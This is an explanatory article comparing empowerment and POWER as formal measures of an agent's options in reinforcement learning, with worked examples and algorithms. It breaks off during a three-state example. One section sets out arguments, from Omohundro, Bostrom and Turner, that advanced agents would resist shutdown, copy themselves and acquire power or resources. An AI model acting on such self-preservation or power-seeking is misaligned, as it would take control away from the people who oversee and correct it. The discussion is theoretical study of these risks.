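# Power and empowerment in reinforcement learning: two formal measures of an agent's options

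## What does each measure set out to capture?

Empowerment and POWER are two formal measures of how much an agent can do from its current position. For example, they quantify how much more a person with money and a free afternoon can do than a person locked in a room. Both apply to agents in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies systems that act in an environment and collect reward. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defines empowerment as the amount of information, in bits, that an agent can send through its actions into what it later senses. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines POWER as, roughly, how well an ideal agent would do from a given position, on average over many possible goals. The capitals distinguish POWER from power in the everyday sense.

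It is easy to see which of the two people has more options, but computing the difference is harder because the everyday word leaves a good deal open. It doesn't specify which options count. The prisoner can hum any tune and stand in any corner, so a bare count of possible actions might rank the locked room above a seat in a cinema. The comparison also depends on the time span. If the door opens in an hour, the two people differ greatly over that hour and hardly at all over the next year. Options depend on skill as well, since a piano gives a trained pianist many options and most people one or two. Turner and colleagues raise the extreme case of a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket, yet it seems wrong to credit an ordinary player with the power to win.

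Empowerment treats two outcomes as different when the agent's sensors can distinguish them, and it covers a fixed number of future steps. POWER is based on goals rather than sensor readings. It weights the future by a discount rate and, in its standard form, assumes the agent makes no mistakes.

### A robot in four rooms

A small example introduces the vocabulary. A robot starts in the hall of a four-room house and can press two buttons, left and right. The left door leads to a cupboard, which locks permanently behind the robot. The right door leads to the kitchen. The robot can't return from the kitchen to the hall, but it can move back and forth between the kitchen and the study.

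| Room | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Cupboard | Kitchen |
| Cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard |
| Kitchen | Kitchen | Study |
| Study | Kitchen | Study |

Each room is a state, each button is an action, and each entry in the table is a transition. Every transition here is certain, but in general an action gives a probability for each possible next state. States, actions and transition probabilities make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The example has no goal so far, and Turner and colleagues call such a model a rewardless MDP.

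A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state and stands for a goal. Suppose the study is worth 1 per time step, the cupboard 0.6, and the hall and kitchen nothing. How much a delayed reward counts depends on the discount rate, written γ, a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks reward for every step of waiting. The optimal value of a state is then the most that any policy can expect to collect from there:

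V*(s) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected sum R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s.

With γ at 0.9, the robot in the hall can collect 5.4 by going left into the cupboard and 8.1 by going right and on to the study, so the optimal value of the hall is 8.1. With γ at 0.5, the cupboard is the better choice, yielding 0.6 against 0.5 for the study. The two routes are equal at γ = 0.6. The house and goal are the same in both cases, and only the weight given to later rewards has changed.

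Empowerment needs a different set of concepts, from the theory of information that Claude Shannon developed for communication channels. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a random quantity, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a foregone conclusion has none. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one quantity reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later sensor reading S,

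I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where the last term is the uncertainty about the reading that remains once the action is known.

Suppose the robot in the hall picks its button by tossing a fair coin, and a sensor then reports which room it is in. The reading reveals which button it pressed, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the robot starts in the cupboard, both buttons give the same reading, and the mutual information is zero. If the hall's right-hand door jams so that half the presses of "right" land the robot in the cupboard, the mutual information for the hall falls to about 0.31 bits.

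Mutual information also depends on how the robot chooses its actions. A robot that always presses left transmits no information, even from a hall with two good doors. Empowerment is a channel capacity, which removes this dependence because it is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv stress in a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, that they want to know how much an agent could change in principle, which generally differs from how much it does change.

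### Empowerment as a general utility function

Designers of adaptive systems usually write a utility function to tell each system what to prefer, and they have to invent and adjust a new one for every system and task. Klyubin and colleagues at Hertfordshire began by asking how nature avoids this problem. One answer is homeostasis, since an organism that keeps its temperature and sugar level steady always has a signal about what to do next. But the variables to regulate have to evolve separately for each kind of organism.

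They conjectured that there is a utility function that applies to every species and is local, meaning that an individual can use it without a long history of experience or knowledge of the whole world. Such a function might help animals survive where a single mistake can kill them and where their populations are too small to adapt quickly through natural selection.

Their examples are sugar around a bacterium, social status among chimpanzees and money in a person's bank account. Each is too specific to serve as the universal function, but in each case having more of the quantity opens up more possibilities: places to reproduce, choice of mates, things to buy. The board game Othello is a more formal precedent. Players improved their strategy when they discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, and learned to seek more of it, other things being equal.

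Counting moves does not carry over directly to a robot or an animal, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several. It is also unclear who decides whether two results are the same. Turning a page with the left hand instead of the right leads to the same page but feels different. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, though the patient never perceives any effect. Klyubin and colleagues count only control that the agent can sense, following the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals see the world in terms of what they can perceive and do there. An agent's control therefore depends on how many distinguishable outcomes it can reliably bring about, so an agent with a hundred actions but only one perceivable outcome has none.

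That decision has odd consequences, which they accept. For an animal that lives in total darkness, eyes add nothing to empowerment, so if eyes take resources to maintain, selection for empowerment favours losing them. If the animal can produce a flash that it can see, the same selection preserves both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

### POWER as a test of instrumental convergence

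The other measure came out of an argument about advanced AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain drives, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. By drives he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The published version (Omohundro, 2008) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, will resist shutdown and copy itself onto other machines. He later shortened the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), saying that a robot with the goal of playing good chess has a reason to stay on because it plays no chess when off.

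Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its general form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He first defends an orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. We therefore can't infer an agent's final goals from its intelligence, and a superintelligent machine might have counting grains of sand as its only goal. Under his instrumental convergence thesis, however, some of what such agents do is still predictable. Bostrom argues that certain intermediate aims improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

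Bostrom qualifies the thesis more than later writers sometimes do. Extra resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that can't easily gather and use them. And we can know that an agent will pursue an instrumental aim without knowing what actions it will take to achieve it. Bostrom also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Filing a tax return, for example, serves many human purposes, but nobody has a drive to do it.

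The thesis is plausible but imprecise. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing philosophical accounts can support it. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker had objected that the worry projects human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues wanted to restate this dispute in terms that allowed proofs. They asked whether the best policy for most reward functions avoids shutdown and keeps options open, and if so, what feature of the environment makes this true.

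Turner told AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that he came to the question from the more practical problem of stopping an agent from doing damage on the way to its goal. His method penalizes the agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals, which were random reward functions in the first experiments. An agent trained this way walked around a box that it could have pushed irreversibly into a corner. Turner did not know why the ability to pursue random goals should correspond to the kind of damage that people mind. He worked through small MDPs to find out, and came to think that the explanation would also be relevant to instrumental convergence.

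Turner and colleagues adopt the dispositional view from philosophy, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money, for example, gives an agent power because it is useful for many goals, while physical restraint reduces power because it gets in the way of most. In an MDP, optimal value measures how well an agent could serve one reward function, so its average over a distribution of reward functions measures how well the agent could serve a range of them. POWER is that average with some normalisation.

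### What each measure is for

The two projects share much the same intuition, and both use money as an example, but they put the intuition to different uses. Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as something to maximise. An agent can increase its empowerment by moving to places where its actions have more perceivable effect, or by changing its sensors and actuators. The agent can estimate empowerment itself, or evolution can use it as a fitness function without the agent knowing anything about it. Their motto is "everything else being equal, keep your options open". The agent maximises empowerment in place of a task-specific goal, or until it has one.

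Turner and colleagues proposed POWER as a tool for reasoning about agents that maximise something other than POWER. An observer may not know the agent's reward function, in which case the distribution over reward functions can represent the observer's uncertainty. Their theorems also apply when the reward function is known.

This affects what we can fairly require of each measure. If an animal or robot is to act on a quantity, it must be able to compute that quantity from what is available to it. POWER doesn't have to meet this requirement. Its definition refers to the best possible policy for every reward function in the distribution, often infinitely many, which is acceptable in a theorem but which a robot could not realistically use to choose its actions.

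The two uses are not completely distinct. Klyubin and colleagues also make the empirical conjecture that evolution adapts sensors and actuators toward greater empowerment. Turner suggested to AXRP that a power-maximising policy might serve as a safe default for comparison in small, closed environments, but agreed that it would be a bad default in the real world.

### Three predictions that are easy to confuse

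Discussions of power-seeking AI often run three claims together: some states leave many options open, agents with most goals will therefore head for those states, and so a trained system will seek power. Each claim is a different prediction and needs its own evidence.

In the four-room house, the kitchen offers more options than the cupboard, whatever the robot is built to do and even if nobody switches it on. Empowerment and POWER are both measures of states in this sense. Given an environment and a few settings, each assigns a number to a state.

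A state's power does not determine what an agent will do there, because that also depends on the agent's goal and competence. If the robot that values the cupboard at 0.6 and the study at 1 is impatient enough, its optimal policy is to walk into the cupboard. Turner gave a less obvious example on AXRP, in which an agent can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and can spend one extra step on an upgrade that adds that spot. The upgrade increases the agent's power, but for most destinations the optimal policy is to skip it and teleport straight there. So it is not true by definition that optimal policies seek power. Turner and colleagues claim in their title that optimal policies *tend* to seek power, meaning that they do so for most reward functions in environments with a certain structure. This claim needs a proof because it does not follow directly from how much power each state has.

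Which goal a policy will learn depends on training, which neither of the other predictions involves. Suppose engineers reward the robot for reaching the study, and a lamp is lit in the study during every training run. "Go to the study" and "go to the lamp" then earn the same reward, but if the lamp is moved to the cupboard, the two goals lead the robot to different places. Nobody can tell from the table of transitions and the reward function which goal the robot has learned. Turner made the same point to AXRP with a simpler goal. He said engineers know how to specify, through a webcam, that an agent should see red for as long as possible, but a policy trained on that specification might pursue something else.

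Bostrom's list of ways to predict a superintelligence's behavior shows where this gap lies. One can rely on the designers' competence if they succeed in giving the system the goal they intend, on inheritance if the system is built as a copy of a human mind, or on convergent instrumental aims. The last approach takes the agent's final goals as unknown but already in place, and considers what follows from having goals, whatever produced them. Turner and colleagues work within the same limit. Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite MDPs, and they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the full state. Turner told AXRP that, for these reasons, the paper by itself should not shift anyone's estimate of real-world AI risk by much.

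## How is empowerment defined and calculated?

Klyubin and colleagues define n-step empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the sensor reading that follows the last one:

𝔈 = the maximum, over all p(aⁿ), of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ).

Aⁿ is the sequence of actions starting at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading n steps later. The probability distribution p(aⁿ) gives the chance of choosing each sequence. The environment determines the probability of each final reading given each sequence, and these probabilities make up the channel.

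In this form, the actions are open-loop, meaning the agent chooses the whole sequence of n actions at the start and reads its sensor only at the end.

### Two cases by hand

In a deterministic world, the action sequence determines the final reading, so the uncertainty H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S), the entropy of the reading. Entropy is highest when all reachable readings are equally likely. Empowerment, the maximum mutual information, is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable readings, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their survey *Empowerment — An Introduction*. An agent that can reach four distinguishable readings has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment.

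The robot in the hall of the four-room house has four sequences of two presses, but they lead to only three rooms. Left-left and left-right both end in the cupboard, right-left ends in the kitchen and right-right in the study. Its two-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The robot transmits that much only if it ends up in each room a third of the time. If it tossed a fair coin for each press, it would land in the cupboard half the time and transmit only 1.5 bits. The kitchen has an empowerment of 1 bit over any number of steps, and the cupboard has none.

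With noise, a count of outcomes is no longer enough. Suppose a robot has two buttons, and each produces its own reading with probability 0.9 and the other button's reading with probability 0.1. The buttons are mirror images of each other, so the best distribution uses each half the time. The two readings are then equally likely and H(S) is 1 bit. For someone who knows which button the robot pressed, the remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy of 0.1:

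H(S | A) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Empowerment is the difference, about 0.53 bits, so a failure rate of one in ten removes nearly half of the robot's empowerment. If the buttons worked only half the time, the robot would have no empowerment. It would have the full bit if each button always did the opposite of its label, because the robot could still bring about either reading.

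Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, explain why the maximisation can't be replaced by the simpler method of picking actions uniformly at random. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last action leads to another. The agent can choose between two outcomes, but a uniform choice rarely picks the last action, so the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. The maximising distribution gives that action a probability of one half, which raises the mutual information to 1 bit.

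The error can grow with the number of steps if the environment contains a trap. Jung and colleagues work through an example with three states, one of which has no exit. From a neighbouring state, the agent can choose between two distinct outcomes, but many of the longer sequences end in the trap. Over five steps, choosing sequences uniformly gives the equivalent of 1.14 distinct outcomes, while the maximising distribution still gives 2.

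### A score for the state

The maximising distribution is hypothetical. Under it, a robot in the hall would enter the cupboard, which locks permanently, a third of the time. A robot built to keep its empowerment high would instead calculate the empowerment of each room it could enter next, find 0 bits for the cupboard and 1 bit for the kitchen, and press right.

Salge and colleagues state that the distribution that achieves the channel capacity differs from the one that governs an empowerment-driven agent. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe the maximising distribution as "a device for scoring the state". The standard controller in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) also separates scoring from acting. It first estimates empowerment from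 imagined "probing" sequences, then takes a real action in the direction that increases empowerment.

Empowerment also depends on what we assume the robot knows about the starting state. Suppose a robot can press a button that toggles a lamp. If it knows whether the lamp is lit, it can choose whether the lamp ends up lit, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If it doesn't know, and both starting states are equally likely, the lamp ends up lit with probability one half whether or not the robot presses the button. Its action then carries no information about the final state, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

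Salge and colleagues distinguish state-dependent empowerment from a context-free version, which is calculated by averaging over the unknown state before computing the capacity. The context-free value can never exceed the average of the state-dependent values, and partial knowledge of the state gives a value between the two. Comparisons between states, such as the hall and the cupboard, use the state-dependent version.

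### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When noise affects some actions more than others, symmetry no longer determines the best distribution. The usual way to find it is an iterative procedure that Blahut and Arimoto published independently in 1972. For a finite set of actions or action sequences, the procedure works as follows.

1. Start with a distribution p(a) that gives every action some probability. An action that starts at zero stays at zero.
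2. Work out the overall probability of each reading, p(s), under that distribution.
3. Measure how far each action's results stand out from the overall picture: d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)], where the sum runs over readings.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat until the average of d(a), weighted by p(a), stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

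In the hall with the jammed door, where "right" works only half the time, choosing between the buttons with a fair coin gave 0.31 bits. The algorithm improves on that by giving the reliable left button a higher probability.

| Round | p(left) | p(right) | d(left) | d(right) | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
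| 2 | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At the limit, both actions stand out equally, so shifting probability from one to the other does not increase the information. The empowerment of the hall with the jammed door is therefore about 0.32 bits, slightly more than with the coin toss.

Empowerment is hard to calculate because the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with their length. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten steps. In the version that Jung and colleagues use, the computation per round grows with the square of the number of sequences.

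### What Klyubin and colleagues tested

The first experiments used grids small enough to calculate empowerment exactly. In one, an agent on an infinite grid can move to any of the four adjacent cells or stay put, and it senses its own position. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, about 5.93 bits, in every cell. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box and varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense it.

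| | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |
| Agent does not sense the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box puts up to three cells out of reach, whether or not the agent can sense it. A pushable box adds outcomes, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. At best, the agent can produce about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can't sense the box, those extra outcomes don't count, and the map is as flat as it would be without the box. All four cases used the same formula, and the agent didn't need to be told that boxes matter.

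The second experiment used a 10 × 10 maze. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits across the cells and tended to be higher in cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze. Klyubin and colleagues point out that this relationship would no longer hold if a predator entered the maze. The predator would affect empowerment, but not average distance, if the model treated death as a state in which all actions have the same effect.

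In two further experiments, an evolutionary algorithm designed part of the agent. A source at the centre of a grid emits a signal that weakens with distance, and the agent's sensor compares the signal at several nearby points and reports where it is strongest. The algorithm could choose up to 20 such points. It selected for four-step empowerment, minus a small penalty for each point.

Klyubin and colleagues repeated this for six starting positions. Close to the source, the best sensors recorded roughly the agent's position relative to it, and empowerment reached 4.32 bits, the maximum for a sensor with 20 possible readings. At the farthest position, 20 cells away along both axes, the best sensor recorded only the direction of the source, and empowerment was 2.81 bits.

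They then fixed a sensor with 16 readings and evolved the agent's moves instead. Near the source, the agent reached the full 4 bits of empowerment with four different moves. At the more distant positions, it could not travel far enough in four steps to change its bearing much, so it evolved only two or three different moves and empowerment fell to 2.81 bits. When the experimenters allowed longer jumps, empowerment returned to 4 bits at all six positions.

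These results show that selection for empowerment can adapt a body to its surroundings. They can't show that natural selection works this way, because the algorithm used empowerment as its fitness function. Salge and colleagues reviewed eight years of such research and say that this work does not yet settle the biological hypotheses behind empowerment.

### From grids to continuous control

Early applications needed a small number of states and known transition probabilities. Jung and colleagues aimed to remove both restrictions, but began with a standard grid problem in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The grid has 25 cells, and the passenger's location and destination bring the total to 500 states. Three-step empowerment ranges from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It is high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners. It also rises around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger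 is aboard, around the destination, because picking up and dropping off are extra ways to affect the world. A taxi driver would need to visit these places, and empowerment is higher there even though the calculation includes no reward for deliveries.

For a continuous system such as a swinging pole, the sum over readings in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm becomes an integral, which Jung and colleagues approximate by drawing random samples. They also don't assume that the agent knows the dynamics. Instead, they use a statistical method called Gaussian process regression to learn the dynamics from transitions the agent has observed. This method also gives the uncertainty of each prediction.

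In a continuous world without noise, even slightly different actions usually lead to different states, so every state would receive the maximum score. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to their deterministic simulations, and interpret it as the limited precision of real sensors and motors.

They tested agents that always choose the action leading to the next state with the highest empowerment. In their three simulated physical systems, this brought the agents to or near the states that engineers normally set as goals, such as a pole balanced upright. The tasks suit the method, however, because in each one the agent has to keep a system in a stable region, and failure leaves it with little control. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state with low empowerment.

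Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, judged the sampling method too slow for a working robot. They modelled the dynamics with neural networks that output Gaussian distributions, for which the main calculation has an exact formula. In their test on a simulated pendulum, empowerment was again highest when the pendulum was upright and motionless.

A more recent approach replaces the real channel with a simpler one. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat the agent's actions as small disturbances to the path that the system would follow by itself, and keep only the linear part of the response. They then assume Gaussian actions and Gaussian sensor noise. A matrix F records how sensitive the final state is to each action, and the capacity of such a channel is a textbook result. If every direction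 has the same unit noise, it is

𝔈 ≈ the maximum of ½ Σ log₂(1 + ρᵢ²σᵢ), with Σ σᵢ no greater than P.

The ρᵢ are the singular values of F, which measure how strongly the agent can push the outcome in each independent direction. P limits the total strength of the actions, and σᵢ is the share that goes to direction i. The water-filling algorithm finds the best shares, giving the most to directions where the agent has the most influence and nothing to directions where its influence is too weak. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) uses the same reduction and notes that numerical differentiation can supply F when the equations of motion are unknown.

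However, the result holds only for weak control, so a system that responds very differently to a hard push than to a gentle one may get a misleading score. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* relaxes one part of this simplification by letting the planned actions, not just small disturbances around zero control, influence the capacity.

The faster calculation makes it feasible to study groups of agents. Shah and colleagues treat the other agents' actions as interference on each agent's channel. When they joined two pendulums by a tendon and let each maximise its own empowerment, one came to dominate if their strengths differed, and they cooperated if their strengths were similar. A simulated flock of 125 agents split into two groups moving in opposite directions.

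### Variational lower bounds

In large systems it may be impossible to list the action sequences or write down the channel at all. Researchers then settle for a number that the true mutual information can't fall below. For any decoder q, meaning a model that looks at the final reading and assigns a probability to each action sequence that might have produced it,

I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + the average of log₂ q(A | S).

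Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace this bound to Barber and Agakov (2003) and its use for agents of this kind to Mohamed and Rezende (2015). The idea is that if someone can work out the agent's action from the result, the action must have affected the result. The two sides are equal when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right.

For the robot with the 90 per cent reliable buttons, a decoder that names the matching button with 90 per cent confidence gives the true value, 0.53 bits. A decoder with 70 per cent confidence gives 0.36 bits, and one with 99 per cent confidence gives 0.32. In practice the decoder is a neural network, and training adjusts both the network and the distribution of actions to raise the bound. A low estimate may therefore mean that the agent has little control or that the decoder is poor. If actions are harder to decode in one state than in another, the estimates may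 rank the two states wrongly.

### Feedback and whole trajectories

An agent that fixes its actions in advance can't correct for surprises. Suppose the lamp from the earlier example switches on or off at random just before the robot's turn. A robot that has already decided whether to press has no influence on the lamp's final state, but one that looks first can leave it lit or dark, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. Salge and colleagues nonetheless expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, while adding a great deal of computation. They also cite Capdepuy (2010), who showed in an example that feedback increases empowerment.

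Ordinary mutual information is the wrong tool for closed-loop agents because it has no direction. A robot that presses left whenever a distant lighthouse flashes shares information with the lighthouse but has no effect on it. Capdepuy's solution was directed information, which Massey introduced in 1990:

I(A₁:ₙ → S₁:ₙ) = the sum, over steps i from 1 to n, of I(A₁:ᵢ; Sᵢ | S₁:ᵢ₋₁).

Each term in the sum measures how much the actions so far help to predict the next sensor reading, beyond what can be predicted from the earlier readings alone. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of the sum over all policies that can choose actions based on what the agent has sensed.

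The sum also includes every reading along the way, whereas the original n-step form uses only the last. Klyubin and colleagues already allowed for this in their 2005 definition, saying that the whole sequence of later readings, or the agent's memory, could replace the final reading.

Using whole trajectories instead of endpoints can reverse a ranking. Over two presses, a robot that starts in the kitchen can end in either of two rooms, so the endpoint form gives the kitchen 1 bit, less than the hall's 1.58. But the robot can be in the kitchen or the study after each press, which makes four distinguishable histories, so the trajectory form gives the kitchen 2 bits. The hall has three possible histories and stays at 1.58 bits, so it now ranks below the kitchen.

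Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) developed a version called process empowerment that takes feedback into account. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take a similar approach in their own definition, which scores a state by the directed information from actions to the full trajectory, maximised over policies. They show that this value is never lower than the open-loop or endpoint value, because the policies include open-loop sequences and the trajectory includes the endpoint. The upper bound is T log₂ |𝒜| bits for T steps and |𝒜| available actions, and the kitchen reaches it at 2 bits.

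### Plasticity, the reverse direction

Directed information can also be measured from an agent's observations to its actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses this to define an agent's plasticity, which is how much its observations influence its actions. An agent that carries out a fixed list of actions has no plasticity, whatever it observes. The paper also generalises directed information to any interval of an agent's experience, so that the actions and observations can come from different windows of time.

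Formally, an agent turns a history into an action and an environment turns a history into an observation, so the two can swap roles. The agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment over the agent, and the environment's plasticity equals the agent's empowerment over the environment. When two people play poker, for example, each player's influence on the other equals the other's susceptibility to that influence.

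Abel and colleagues also prove that the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same windows can't exceed a limit, which depends on the length of the windows and the number of possible actions and observations. They picture a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can only react. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely. The two measures conflict only near the limit, and an agent may have periods of high plasticity followed by periods of high empowerment.

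Unlike Klyubin and colleagues, Abel and colleagues apply the measure to individual agents as well as to sets of possible agents. An individual agent has only one policy, so there is nothing to maximise over, and the measure gives the agent's actual influence under that policy. Hadi's account of a seminar on the paper, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, describes an experiment with learning agents that choose between two slot machines. The machines, and therefore the channel capacity, were the same for every agent, but agents that started with optimistic estimates of the payouts had more empowerment than pessimistic ones, which tended to stick to one machine.

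An agent with a deterministic policy has zero individual empowerment, because its past observations already determine its next action and the action adds no further information. A chess program that always plays the same winning move in a given position would score zero, even though the capacity of its channel might be large.

### Estimates for language-model agents

The same distinction matters when measuring the empowerment of language models that act in an environment, for instance by issuing commands. A language model's policy depends on the prompt, which may include its memory and written reasoning, and nobody can search over all possible policies. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) therefore uses "effective empowerment", an average of conditional mutual information over the states that the agent encounters under its own policy. The method estimates this average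 from text records of the agent's behaviour. It also differs from the 2005 definition by measuring influence on the underlying state of the environment, whether or not the agent can observe that state.

The paper proposes effective empowerment as a proxy for an agent's capability, on the grounds that an agent with a higher value steers the future more strongly, which leads to a higher expected reward if rewards are spread uniformly over outcomes. However, the proxy can underrate a capable agent. Mutual information conditional on the state requires some variation in the agent's actions in that state, so a model that reliably picks the one right command adds nothing to its empowerment at that step. A low value can therefore reflect a lack of options, a lack of skill or a settled choice.

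The boundary of the system also matters. In the seminar that Hadi describes, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested that a language model without further training has high plasticity, since its output is very sensitive to its input, but low empowerment, since its output changes nothing about the model. Abel tentatively agreed about plasticity but was less sure about empowerment, because a model's output can considerably influence the people who read it. He added that the time window matters, since a model may be highly plastic within one conversation yet show no plasticity over months in which its weights stay the same.

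## How is POWER defined and calculated?

Turner and colleagues use visit distributions to describe an agent's options, because averaging over many goals requires a description they can combine with any reward function.

### Visit distributions

A visit distribution is the discounted count of a policy's visits to each state from a given starting state. A visit at the start counts 1, a visit after one step counts γ, a visit after two steps counts γ², and so on. If the transitions are uncertain, each visit counts in proportion to its probability.

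In the four-room house, the robot has 16 policies, since it must pick one of two buttons in each of four rooms. From the hall, these produce only four visit distributions, because many of the policies differ only in rooms that the robot never enters. With γ at 0.9 they are:

| Plan from the hall | Hall | Cupboard | Kitchen | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left into the cupboard | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
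| Right, then stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Right, then on to the study and stay | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Right, then back and forth | 1 | 0 | 4.74 | 4.26 |

Every row adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). A policy can only move this total around between states.

The value of a plan for a particular goal is the sum of each room's count multiplied by its reward. For the goal that gives the study 1 and the cupboard 0.6, the four plans are worth 5.4, 0, 8.1 and 4.26. The optimal value is the largest of these:

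V*(s, γ) = the maximum, over all visit distributions f available from s, of Σ f(s′)R(s′).

This gives the same 8.1 as before, but it separates the environment from the goal. The transitions and the discount rate determine the table, and the reward function only affects which row is best.

The last row is never the only best choice. If the kitchen has the higher reward, the robot does at least as well by staying there, and if the study does, it should go to the study and stay. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution dominated, and they prove that leaving out the dominated ones does not change the optimal value for any reward function. They suggest that leaving them out might also reduce the computation needed to solve many reward functions in the same environment.

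### From optimal value to POWER

The next step is to average the optimal value over a reward distribution D. The rewards must be bounded so that the average exists. For each reward function drawn from D, the agent uses the policy that is best for that function, rather than one compromise policy that does fairly well on all of them. This assumes that the agent will know its goal by the time it acts.

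Turner and colleagues find two problems with average optimal value as a measure of power. First, it includes the reward of the state where the agent starts, which the agent can't control. If every goal in D gave the hall a reward of 1, the hall's average would go up by 1, even though the robot leaves at its first press and can't come back. They therefore subtract this starting reward, R(s). Rewards from later visits to the same state still count, because the agent can choose whether to return.

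Second, the average usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The counts in a visit distribution add up to 10 at γ = 0.9 but to 100 at γ = 0.99, so the same room would appear about ten times as powerful to the more patient robot. With the first visit removed, the remaining counts add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ brings that total to exactly 1. The full definition is

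POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

POWER is thus on the same scale as the rewards. For the goal in the example, the optimal value in the hall is 8.1 and the hall's reward is 0, so this goal contributes (8.1 − 0) × 0.1/0.9 = 0.9 to the average. The robot first passes through the kitchen, which has no reward and a tenth of the weight, and then stays in the study, which has the other nine tenths of the weight.

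An equivalent form of POWER is easier to calculate by hand. For each goal, the agent picks the next state that gives it the highest value from that state onwards. POWER is the average of these values over all goals, multiplied by (1 − γ).

POWER has a definite limit at both γ = 0 and γ = 1, even though the formula divides by zero at γ = 0 and the optimal value can be infinite at γ = 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes at a bounded rate as γ varies, which guarantees these limits. Only the reward of the next state matters at γ = 0, while at γ = 1 only the long-run average reward matters, so the rewards of states the agent passes through on the way to others don't count.

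### Three states with uniform rewards

The standard example draws each state's reward independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The calculations then come down to the expected maximum of several draws. The chance that a single draw is at most v is v, so the chance that n independent draws are all at most v is vⁿ. The largest draw therefore has a density of n·vⁿ⁻¹, and its mean is

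∫₀¹ v · n·vⁿ⁻¹ dv = n/(n + 1).

One draw has an expected value of 1/2, and the larger of two draws has an expected value of 2/3.

Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for three states. The first is a terminal state, like the cupboard. The robot has no choice there, so it collects the cupboard's reward forever. After normalisation, its average return equals the average of a single reward draw, so the cupboard's POWER is 1/2 at every discount rate.

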